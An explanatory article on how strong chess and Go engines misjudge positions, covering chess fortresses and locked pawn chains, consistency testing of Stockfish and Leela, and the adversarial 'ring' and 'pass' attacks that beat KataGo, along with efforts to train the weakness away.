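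In their other example from the championship, Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped Stockfish's rook on b3. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation didn't show White as worse until several moves later, and it lost the game.

Monroe and Chalmers checked that their network was responding to the trap itself. In the original position, it gave the pawn push a probability of 37%. When they removed the white pawn on b2, which helped block the rook's escape, the probability fell below 5%.

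### Locked pawn chains

A locked position can fool an engine even when material is equal. In the King's Indian Defence, a popular opening, White's pawns on d5 and e4 often face Black's on d6 and e5. Neither side can easily open the centre, so White attacks on the queenside and Black on the kingside. Each attack needs many preparatory moves, most of them without captures.

In a 2017 Business Standard column, the correspondence player Devangshu Datta wrote that such slow build-ups were where engines really failed. They would rate the position roughly equal until one side was suddenly winning. The decisive attack was too many moves away for the search to reach, and the evaluation at the end of each line didn't show whose attack would arrive first.

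Datta wrote before Stockfish had a neural network. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) tested later versions on two positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged in its match against AlphaZero. Stockfish 12 and 14, the first two tested versions with a neural network, both evaluated one of the positions as level. Neither position was a King's Indian attack, so the test doesn't show whether Stockfish still has that weakness.

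An opponent can also use locked pawns to set a trap. Copeland describes a game in which László Hazai was in trouble and offered his queen to Arshak Petrosian. Petrosian took it, the position locked up, and he could do nothing with his extra material. Copeland says an engine would take the queen just as readily.

This is closer to an exploit than the Penrose position is, because the misjudgment leads directly to the bad move. A player would still have to reach a position where such an offer works, and the reward is a draw from a bad position.

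### Plans that take too long

Some apparent fortresses can be broken. In a 1981 study by Paul Lamford, White has a much stronger army stuck behind a wall of pawns. White can win, but only with a long plan.

Readers who discussed the study under Friedel's article found the right plan but struggled with the details. White rearranges the king and rooks, sacrifices the queen on a2, and breaks through with a pawn. One reader took 12 moves to prepare the sacrifice, then found a defence for Black that led to a draw. Another replied that the sacrifice works if White first puts the rooks on better squares.

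An engine has little to guide it through such a plan. The preparatory moves all score about the same, because nothing changes until the queen sacrifice, and the sacrifice looks like a blunder until the search reaches the breakthrough. The evaluation may correctly favour White, but that doesn't help the engine choose between rook moves. An engine that misses the plan fails to win, though it's in no danger of losing.

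Stockfish and Leela have trouble with different endgame studies. *Chess AI* (2021) tested them on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed endgame with a long forced win, and Stockfish 14 solved it far more efficiently than Leela. Composers try to make the key moves look bad, and Leela's search rarely visits moves to which its policy assigns a low probability.

Zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they could pass, can also take many moves to appear. Copeland shows a game in which the engine Stoofvlees detected an approaching zugzwang, but Stockfish didn't detect it in time and lost.

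### Why not add a rule for fortresses?

Illescas proposed a simple test to Friedel. If an engine's best moves all have exactly the same score, and that score doesn't change as the search gets deeper, neither side can make progress and the position is a draw.

The Lamford study is a problem for this rule because the position looks just as static, but White can win. One reader pointed out that people would probably call both the Illescas and Lamford positions drawn, while engines would call both winning, so people and engines would each be right about one of them. He suspected that false fortresses were far more common than real ones, in which case the engines' bias would be right more often.

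People misjudge fortresses too. Illescas first composed his study in 2006, then found that Black could decline the rook and eventually break in. He had to change the position to make it a draw.

A fortress check would also slow the engine down. Another reader guessed that it would use 1–5% of an engine's computing time and matter in 0.001% of positions. Stockfish lost 68 Elo points when its speed fell by almost half. At that rate, an engine that gave up 1–5% of its computing time would lose about 1 to 6 Elo points, while a mistake that loses half a game point in one game in 1,000 lowers its rating by only about 0.35 Elo points.

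A commenter on the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* also thought that it wouldn't be very hard to build a slightly weaker Stockfish that recognised fortresses, but that the extra complexity hadn't been worth it.

### Searching for errors automatically

The examples so far came from people who knew what to look for. The consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues don't require that knowledge, because they only compare positions that should have the same value.

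The table shows how often Leela's assessment, on its scale from −1 to 1, changed after its recommended move was played. Longer searches made large changes much rarer.

| Positions searched per assessment | Changed by more than 0.25 | Changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

With a search of 400 positions, playing a forced move changed the assessment by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of cases, and swapping the colours did so in 0.01%.

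Fluri and colleagues also looked for errors deliberately. They started with random boards without pawns, kept those where Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated, then swapped or moved pieces and tested again. Three runs with 1,600 positions per search found differences above 0.75 in 0.08% to 0.2% of boards, compared with 0.01% of random boards. An attacker can therefore find more errors than random testing suggests, although this method allowed pieces to be placed anywhere.

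Stockfish 15.1 was tested with a search of 81,000 positions, which made it about as strong as Leela with 400. Its assessment changed by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of its recommended moves. That was about 25 times Leela's rate, but the ratio exaggerates the gap in reliability because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily. The search was also tiny, taking about 0.06 seconds at 1.29 million positions a second.

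Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation gave more consistent results than its neural network, but it had to search 4.1 million positions to match the network's strength. When both searched 81,000 positions, the old evaluation was about as inconsistent or worse, so the longer search probably explains most of the difference in consistency.

Software engineers use a similar method, called metamorphic testing, to test programs whose correct output they don't know. In 2023, Manuel Méndez and colleagues applied it to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found frequent inconsistencies. In 2025, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and concluded that the method wasn't yet an effective way to find real faults in Stockfish.

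The original study searched to a depth of only 10 and included many randomly generated positions. Martin and colleagues got similar results under the same conditions. Swapping the colours changed the score by more than a pawn and by a large proportion in about 10% of positions. When they kept only positions from real games, the share fell to about 1%.

They then searched 21,000 positions from Lichess games to depth 20. In a test that compared each position with its left-to-right mirror image, evaluation differences of more than about 0.3 pawns almost disappeared. They also let Stockfish analyse 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the inconsistencies stopped beyond a certain depth.

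Stockfish could still score a position very differently at particular depths when the colours were swapped. At depth 20, it scored one position from a Magnus Carlsen game at +0.66 for White. With the colours swapped, it gave Black a lead of 2.17 instead of 0.66. The two scores agreed again at depth 21, and consistently from depth 25.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish generates its moves. Changing the board changes this order, which affects what the search prunes. When they forced Stockfish to use the same order for both versions, 95% of the differences on random positions at depth 10 disappeared, as did 64% of those on Lichess positions. At depth 20, this eliminated only 5–10% of the differences but reduced about half to negligible size.

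These tests can't detect errors that an engine makes consistently. If Stockfish scores a fortress at +7 for White, and the same fortress with the colours swapped at +7 for Black, it passes the test. Martin and colleagues' results are good evidence that a deep search removes most random errors in realistic positions, but they provide little evidence about how well engines judge positions where one side's extra material is useless.

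### Networks without search and language models

Chess programs that don't search can fail much more badly on unfamiliar positions than those that do. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) trained a network to copy Stockfish's best move without searching. They removed any training position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on the same colour of square.

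In ordinary positions, the network always played a legal move and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. In positions with extra pieces, 97% of its moves were legal and 30% matched Stockfish's. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were legal and 2% matched.

The network had also not been trained on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In those positions it matched Stockfish's top move 23% of the time, but 89% of its moves were in Stockfish's top ten. This is a milder failure, since many opening moves are about equally good.

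Language models do even worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 pairs of pawnless positions, each pair consisting of a position and its 180-degree rotation. The most consistent model scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often labelled the rotated position illegal.

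Neither result is much evidence about Stockfish or Leela at full strength. Both engines generate their moves from the rules, so they can't play an illegal one, and they check each move by searching ahead. Hu and colleagues also kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 0.8 pawns of each other at depth 10, so they tested only positions where the engine was already fairly consistent.

### How often does this happen in a real game?

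Nobody seems to have counted how often engines reach these positions from the normal starting position. The reader's figure of 0.001% was a guess. The two championship games show that errors involving fortresses and trapped pieces happen between top engines, but Monroe and Chalmers picked those games as examples, so we can't infer a rate from them. Engine tournaments usually start from set openings, which can lead to positions the engines would have avoided.

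Some simple fortresses are no longer a problem. Datta mentioned endings in which a queen tries to beat a rook and a pawn. These have five pieces, counting the kings, and databases of perfect play now cover every position with up to seven. An engine with access to them can look up the correct result without evaluating or searching.

An opponent can't easily force the more complicated cases. To reach the Penrose position, Black has to promote two pawns to bishops, so that it has three bishops on dark squares, and trap its own queen and both rooks. No sensible engine would play this way. Building a fortress in a normal game is more realistic, but the defender has to survive long enough to build it and usually gets only a draw.

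Locked pawns are the most plausible target because they arise from ordinary openings, and an engine that misjudges them has no reason to avoid them. But the engine can often prevent the lock by capturing with a pawn before it is blocked, and it may do this simply because it rates the open position higher.

Winning is even harder, because the engine also has to make a mistake once the position is locked. Rybka made one against Nakamura when it opened the position to avoid a draw. There seems to be no published case of a person repeatedly getting a full-strength current engine to make this kind of mistake.

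## How did unusual play beat the strongest Go programs?

Wang and colleagues' adversarial program beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo rates as safe until just before the adversary captures it. The adversary otherwise plays Go very badly. Human players have copied its method and beaten several top programs. KataGo's developers and outside researchers have since tried to remove the weakness through training, with partial success.

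### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, where they stay unless captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and dead if its owner can't save it. Most living groups enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can never fill both, because a stone played into one would have no liberties and couldn't capture the group while the other stayed open. When two groups without two eyes have trapped each other, the players race to fill the liberties of each other's group, and the player whose group has more liberties usually wins.

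A player can also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, by playing itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in a similar way, but it played every game against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. In self-play, the losing side learns to counter a trick, but the victim couldn't learn, so a trick that worked once kept working. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

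Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses one network to suggest moves for both sides, which makes sense in self-play. Here it would have modelled KataGo as playing like the adversary. They therefore changed the search so that it chose KataGo's replies at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's own policy network.

This takes little compute, but it treats KataGo as if it played without searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of those points. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move, the adversary's search then needs about 4,096 times as much compute, so the researchers mostly used the first version.

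The adversary started with random weights. A network like that loses nearly every game against a strong program, so it learns little from the results. Using KataGo's training method helped, because it also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, which lets it learn even from lost games. It also helped to start against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

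The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't read the network's weights.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary exploited the scoring. It took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones, which any human player would call dead, through the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo appeared to be far ahead and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won.

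The adversary won because KataGo was playing under Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring designed for computers. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. Under Tromp-Taylor, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary's stones scattered through KataGo's territory kept most of it from counting, while the adversary's own corner counted in full.

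This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It was much less effective when KataGo used search. With KataGo at 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games using the model of KataGo that needed less compute and 88% using the more accurate one.

Lan and colleagues objected that this is not how people decide a game of Go, and that KataGo would win these games on any realistic judgment. The objection is reasonable, although KataGo had trained under the same rules and should have learned not to pass. Wang and colleagues easily fixed the problem by barring KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside completely secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

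### The ring

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo. It found an attack that doesn't depend on the scoring at all, because it ends with a capture:

1. The adversary makes a small group in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, usually winning the game on the spot.

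KataGo gets many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the research, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

The adversary won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

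Extra search helps KataGo surprisingly little. Against the original version, without the passing repair, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million, a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

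KataGo's search misses the trick because the capture comes many moves after the decisive mistake, and the network misjudges the ring at nearly every step in between. Searching further mostly adds evaluations from the same mistaken network.

The adversary doesn't rely on deep calculation. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't help. Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple attacks by hand, but none worked well against the repaired KataGo, so the adversary had found an attack that was hard to guess.

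### Doing it by hand

People beat the adversary easily. The researchers put it on the KGS Go Server, an online Go site, for a month, and even novices won against it. Tony Wang himself, a self-described weak amateur, also beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and another of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

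Pelrine's wins matter more to the question of exploits than the adversary's because he used an idea that he could adapt to whatever the bot did. He had no access to the bot's network during the games and wasn't replaying a memorised sequence. Other players have since used the same idea against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

### Other programs and other attacks

The adversary itself did poorly against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still modelled both opponents as KataGo, so it often mispredicted their moves.

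Those are still remarkable scores for such a weak player. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 3.5% is rated about 580 points below the opponent. A player 580 points below the best human would be a strong professional, and ELF is better than any human.

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method to estimate exploitability and used it to attack a private copy of AlphaZero at about the same time. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. At 800 visits, that copy played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. So KataGo wasn't the only strong Go program that could be exploited, although the evidence against it is stronger because the attack on KataGo still worked at far higher visit counts.

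Lan and colleagues instead edited positions directly. They added one or two stones where these made no difference, using a strong program with 800 visits to check that the chances of winning hadn't changed. Then they looked for cases where the target program switched to a bad move. With two added stones, they found such a case in 58% of the games they tried against KataGo at 50 visits, and in over 90% against networks playing without search. Amateurs who looked at a sample agreed in 90% of cases that the new move was obviously worse.

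An opponent can't normally produce these positions, because the program would first have to waste a move or pass. The results show that irrelevant details can confuse KataGo's network, but not how to beat it in a game.

### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks its network learned a way of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but fails for groups that form a ring. The network was mainly convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Information about a distant part of the board had to pass from neighbour to neighbour, layer by layer.

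Suppose each stone passes its neighbours a running total of the liberties found so far in that direction. This works on a line of stones because a stone in the middle can add the total from its left to the total from its right.

On a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they count the same liberties again. In a ring of 12 stones with 3 liberties in all, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals have each collected all 3 after 12 steps. Their sum is 6, and after another lap it is 12, so a group that is nearly captured looks safe. Programmers make much the same mistake when they write code that explores a network of connections without marking the places it has already visited.

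The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has extracted such an algorithm from KataGo. The network also has components that pool information from the whole board, though this general summary wouldn't necessarily show which stones form a ring.

A more careful counting method would use more of the network's capacity, and self-play rarely rewards one. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and KataGo handles them well.

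Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. If he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, KataGo's evaluation becomes sensible again. The error appears whether the ring's liberties are mostly outside it or shared with the group inside. These results suggest that the ring itself causes the error, although large races between groups are difficult for Go programs in general.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a ring. The network's internal signals were much the same for both positions until layer 26, where a few of them diverged sharply. Later training on ring positions changed those signals.

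When Wu set out this explanation in early 2023, he said he was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples were the main reasons for the problem, even if the details were wrong.

Wu had known about the misjudgment for some time. Posting on a Go forum as lightvector, he recalls in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he tested other programs after the weakness first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and found that they had it too. So people knew that KataGo misjudged rings about two years before anyone showed that an opponent could reliably make it build one and lose.

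### Adding rings to the training games

If the problem is a shortage of examples, training on more of them should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. They later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, KataGo's judgments of many such positions had changed greatly.

The new networks beat the original adversary. It won none of 50 games against one from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, using about half as much computing as the original training, and it started winning. It still used rings, with slight changes.

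*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports further attacks on later networks. The developers added examples of the new attacks in February 2024, and the researchers then found another attack.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the extra positions | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
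| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

These rates depend on how long each adversary trained, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean KataGo got worse. The retrained adversary from 2023 won only 7 of 40 games (17.5%) when KataGo used 100,000 visits. The extra positions made KataGo harder to beat, but adversaries could still beat it.

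The gift attack relies on Go's superko rule instead of a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's that had been dead comes back to life.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, Wu calls this a simple blind spot only two or three moves deep. The shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The superko rule almost never matters, and when Wu changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. Because the punishment comes so soon, search corrects this mistake much more easily than the ring mistake, and the gift adversary's win rate does fall faster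 as KataGo searches more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The same researchers then tried to prepare KataGo for new versions of the attack. They trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the ring adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. That 18% is more than 200 times the share of ring games that KataGo's developers first used.

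KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, because its stored training data included games from every round.

Even so, the last adversary won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. It had used about a quarter as much computing as KataGo had in total. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who understands the idea finds these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned them more or less one at a time.

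The researchers also trained another adversary that had not been used in the nine rounds. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. The new adversary still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing as KataGo.

But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. Another new adversary also failed against deeper search. The original attack had quickly gone from beating shallow searches to beating deep ones, so the nine rounds gave some protection. An attacker who stopped at these two adversaries would have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe at high visit counts, but the ninth adversary shows that it wasn't.

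Wu thinks the difficulty comes from the number of possible rings. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing against a group outside it, and there may be another ring within it. An adversary needs only one combination that works, so training against it doesn't teach the network to handle the others. Ordinary races between groups have just as many variations, but they come up so often in self-play that the network learns them fairly well.

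More rounds of finding attacks and training KataGo to stop them might eventually cover enough cases. The main obstacle is computing power, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as the training did.

### A network that can look across the whole board

Wu blamed convolutional networks as well as missing examples. To test this, the researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate any two points on the board without having to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The program learned entirely from its own games, so it couldn't have copied the weakness from KataGo.

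It was weaker than KataGo, but it beat professionals in two games out of three, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. After some retraining, the adversary used rings again and won 78% of its games against the program at 65,536 visits. The program even misjudged rings on an 11×11 board.

So a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network. Wu may still be right about how KataGo miscounts, since a transformer could get rings wrong in some other way. But the best-supported part of his explanation is the shortage of examples in self-play, which both programs shared. The researchers don't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

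Architecture seems to make some difference. In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had transformer layers. Both learned from the same million human games. The networks then played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of games and against the mixed one in 24%.

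But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, and doing so can change the result greatly. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the pure transformer at 512 visits. The retrained adversary won 78%, even though the transformer searched 128 times as much.

### KataGo's defences in 2026

Wu is more cautious in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and gives another example of a rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it aren't properly connected and the opponent can capture some of them. In a ring, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. People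 also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it after a few examples.

In the same interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, and he credits the hand-made examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are so many possible combinations that the network will always misjudge some large ring.

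KataGo has also released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that they are significantly stronger at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against an adversary trained to beat them. Until someone does, their greater strength is little reason to think they are safe from rings, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when it first lost to one.

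## Is chess safer than Go, or has it been attacked less?

Chess is probably both safer than Go and less often attacked. Mistakes usually become apparent sooner in chess than in Go, and a chess engine can often still draw after a small error. But nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against Leela or Stockfish at full strength, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, so we don't know whether these advantages would be enough to protect a chess engine from such an attack.

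### Chess mistakes show up sooner

A serious chess mistake usually loses material or allows mate within a few moves, where the engine's search can find it. In Go, a group can be doomed dozens of moves before the opponent captures it. Suppose two groups have trapped each other, one with 23 liberties (adjacent empty points) and the other with 22. If the player whose group has 23 liberties goes first, capturing the other group takes 22 moves and 21 replies, so a search has to go 43 plies deep to reach the capture. A person only has to compare 23 with 22. A race between two pawns in chess takes only about ten plies, because a pawn can promote in five moves from its starting square.

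KataGo's losses fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from the actual result in the games it lost. The error stayed high for most of the game and came close to normal only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

The gift attack fits too, since KataGo's mistake is punished quickly and extra search protects it much better from this attack than from the ring. If most chess mistakes are also punished quickly, a deep search should catch most of them.

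But chess also has mistakes that take many moves to show. Stockfish's evaluation of Leela's fortress was wrong for more than 100 moves, and an attack behind locked pawns can take more moves to arrive than an engine can search ahead. An adversary would look for these positions, so it may not matter much that they are less common than in Go.

### The board is smaller

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a full-sized Go board has 361 points. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible Go positions, while the usual estimates for chess are below 10^50. Chess might therefore have fewer strange positions for self-play to miss.

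Self-play can't come close to covering either chess or Go. Even at 200 positions per game, AlphaZero's 44 million training games contained fewer than 10^10 chess positions. An engine has to apply learned patterns to positions it has never seen, and those patterns can fail on chess's smaller board as well as on Go's.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the transformer program misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, though it does not report lost games at that size. That board still has almost twice as many points as a chessboard has squares. An anecdote from online discussion of the KataGo attack describes a small 2018 project that found a way to exploit an AlphaZero-style program at Connect Four, which has only 42 squares. Board size alone therefore looks like a weak explanation.

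### Endgame tables give exact answers

Pieces leave the board during a chess game, and once seven remain, an engine with endgame tables can look up the correct result and can't go wrong. The tables also help earlier, because the search can give an exact score to any line that trades down to seven pieces. Go has nothing comparable for a full-sized board, which fills up as the game goes on.

This makes it hard to beat an engine by waiting for a mistake late in the game. It helps the engine little in locked positions, which need many pawns to stay locked. Illescas's fortress study, for example, has 19 pieces, and the engine has to choose the right capture while all of them are on the board.

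### Stockfish searches differently

Stockfish's alpha-beta search reacts to a single refutation faster than KataGo's MCTS does, and it examines far more positions. Both advantages should help when the refutation is within its search depth.

Leela doesn't have this advantage. It uses MCTS and learned from self-play, like KataGo. If the type of search is what protects chess engines, Leela should be much easier to exploit than Stockfish. Even Stockfish needs its evaluation to detect the problem somewhere in the search tree, which didn't happen with Leela's fortress.

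Regardless of how well it plays, Stockfish is also harder to attack because it has no policy network. Wang and colleagues' less compute-intensive method uses the victim's policy network to predict its replies. Without one, an attacker would have to run Stockfish repeatedly inside the adversary's own search or train a network to imitate it.

Timbers and colleagues suggest imitating any opponent that takes too long to consult. A less accurate imitation makes the attack weaker, but any win against the real opponent still counts. Ruoss and colleagues trained a search-free network to predict Stockfish's assessments, which suggests that a reasonable imitation is possible.

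### Chess is probably a draw

The best evidence that chess is a draw is that top engines can no longer beat each other from the normal starting position. cosmobobak, who develops a chess engine that they rank twelfth in the world, says that top programs draw these games and puts the chance of Stockfish 17 beating a copy of itself at less than 1%. This estimate comes from a forum comment, but the way organisers run engine contests supports it.

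Modern contests start from unbalanced openings. According to cosmobobak, organisers pick early positions where engines agree that the better side is about as likely to win as to draw, an advantage of about one pawn. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so neither gains from the imbalance.

Suppose two equal engines play such a pair, and the better side wins half the time and otherwise draws. One engine comes out ahead whenever one game is a win and the other a draw, which happens in half of all pairs. If only 1% of games from the normal starting position have a winner, one engine comes out ahead in about 2% of pairs, so the organisers would need a huge number of games to find out which engine was stronger. In the 2025 championship final between Stockfish and Leela, 57 of the 100 games had a winner.

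In chess, a slightly inferior move in a level position usually still leads to a draw, so an engine can often make a small mistake without losing. Go games usually can't end in a draw, because White receives compensation for moving second, normally a number of points ending in a half. One side is therefore winning from the first move with perfect play, and in a close game a one-point mistake can change the winner.

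But KataGo lost to the ring attack by more than a point. It was far ahead, and then lost a large group. Counting every close game as a draw would probably have saved it only occasionally. Researchers could check this easily by counting every published game decided by, say, 20 points or less as a draw and seeing how many wins the adversary had left. If nearly all of them remained, the lack of draws in Go would explain very little of the attack's success. A chess engine that misjudged its king's safety as badly as KataGo misjudged its ring's would lose too, even though chess allows draws.

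Draws between engines also don't show that engines are hard to exploit. Two copies of Stockfish have the same blind spots, so neither will exploit a weakness they both miss. Stockfish and Leela may share some blind spots too, because Stockfish's network learned from Leela's data. Their draws are good evidence that chess is a draw with perfect play, but much weaker evidence about whether an opponent built to exploit one engine could beat it.

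cosmobobak draws this distinction by comparing two ideal players. The first never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but otherwise chooses its moves arbitrarily. On the first move, it might play anything except the f-pawn one square or the g-pawn two squares, which cosmobobak doesn't count as drawn. Stockfish would easily draw against this player, because it doesn't try to make the game difficult.

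The second player knows how Stockfish will respond to every move and picks the move that gives the best average result against it, even a losing move if Stockfish won't find the refutation. cosmobobak expects this player to beat Stockfish from the normal starting position by steering towards "lively" play, and thinks the two players could be thousands of Elo points apart in their results against Stockfish.

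An engine developer who is confident that chess is a draw also expects Stockfish to have losing lines. The second player is close to the best response to Stockfish, but a person or a training run may not be able to find even a rough version of it.

### Who has tried to attack a chess engine?

Timbers and colleagues came closest to building an adversary for chess. They designed their method to work in many two-player games and tested it in poker, Go, Connect Four, the board game Scotland Yard and the card game Goofspiel. AlphaZero's training method works for chess as well as Go, but their main paper reports attacks on AlphaZero agents only in Go. Chess comes up only in passing, for instance as an example of a game with draws.

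One of their Go results shows that a stronger program can be easier to exploit. They trained two versions of AlphaZero that learned to estimate the winner in different ways. The weaker version won 23% of its games against the stronger one, a gap of about 207 Elo points. But an attacker trained against the weaker version won about 20% of games, while one trained against the stronger version won about 40%. We therefore can't assume that today's chess engines are harder to exploit than Rybka just because they are much stronger.

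Fluri and colleagues attacked chess engines by searching automatically for positions the engines misjudge, but they did not look for ways to reach such a position from the start of a game and win.

Researchers have attacked Go programs much more than chess engines. Timbers et al., Wang et al., and Lan et al. all targeted strong Go programs within a few years.

Wang and colleagues write that, in principle, researchers could build the same attack "on top of any AlphaZero-style training pipeline". Someone could therefore adapt Leela's training program to produce an adversary, but Leela wouldn't necessarily lose to it. Wang and colleagues also say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they leave other games to future work.

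Cost may partly explain why nobody has done this in chess. The ring adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Few chess hobbyists could pay for that. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing took only about 20 days, but it worked mainly against KataGo without search. A hobbyist could afford a similar attempt against Leela without search. The lack of published results suggests that either few people have tried or those who failed didn't write it up.

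### How much does the silence tell us?

People have been trying to trick chess programs since at least the 1980s, but nobody has published a repeatable way to beat a current engine. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people were to find such a method if it existed.

Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a usable exploit exists. If people would have had a 90% chance of finding it by now, their failure to do so lowers our estimate to about 9%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, our estimate falls just slightly, to about 47%.

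Experience with Go suggests that players can have little chance of finding an engine's weaknesses on their own. KataGo came out in 2019 and Leela Zero about two years earlier, and both enthusiasts and professionals used such programs heavily. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their adversary did. Yet once Pelrine had seen the adversary's games, he could carry out the ring attack without a computer.

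People who discussed the attack online disagreed about whether players could have found it by themselves. One argued that a group of players listing possible weaknesses would have thought of circular groups within their first 1,000 ideas. If 100 good players each tested one idea a week, they would finish the list in ten weeks. The main difficulty would be morale, since most weeks would produce nothing.

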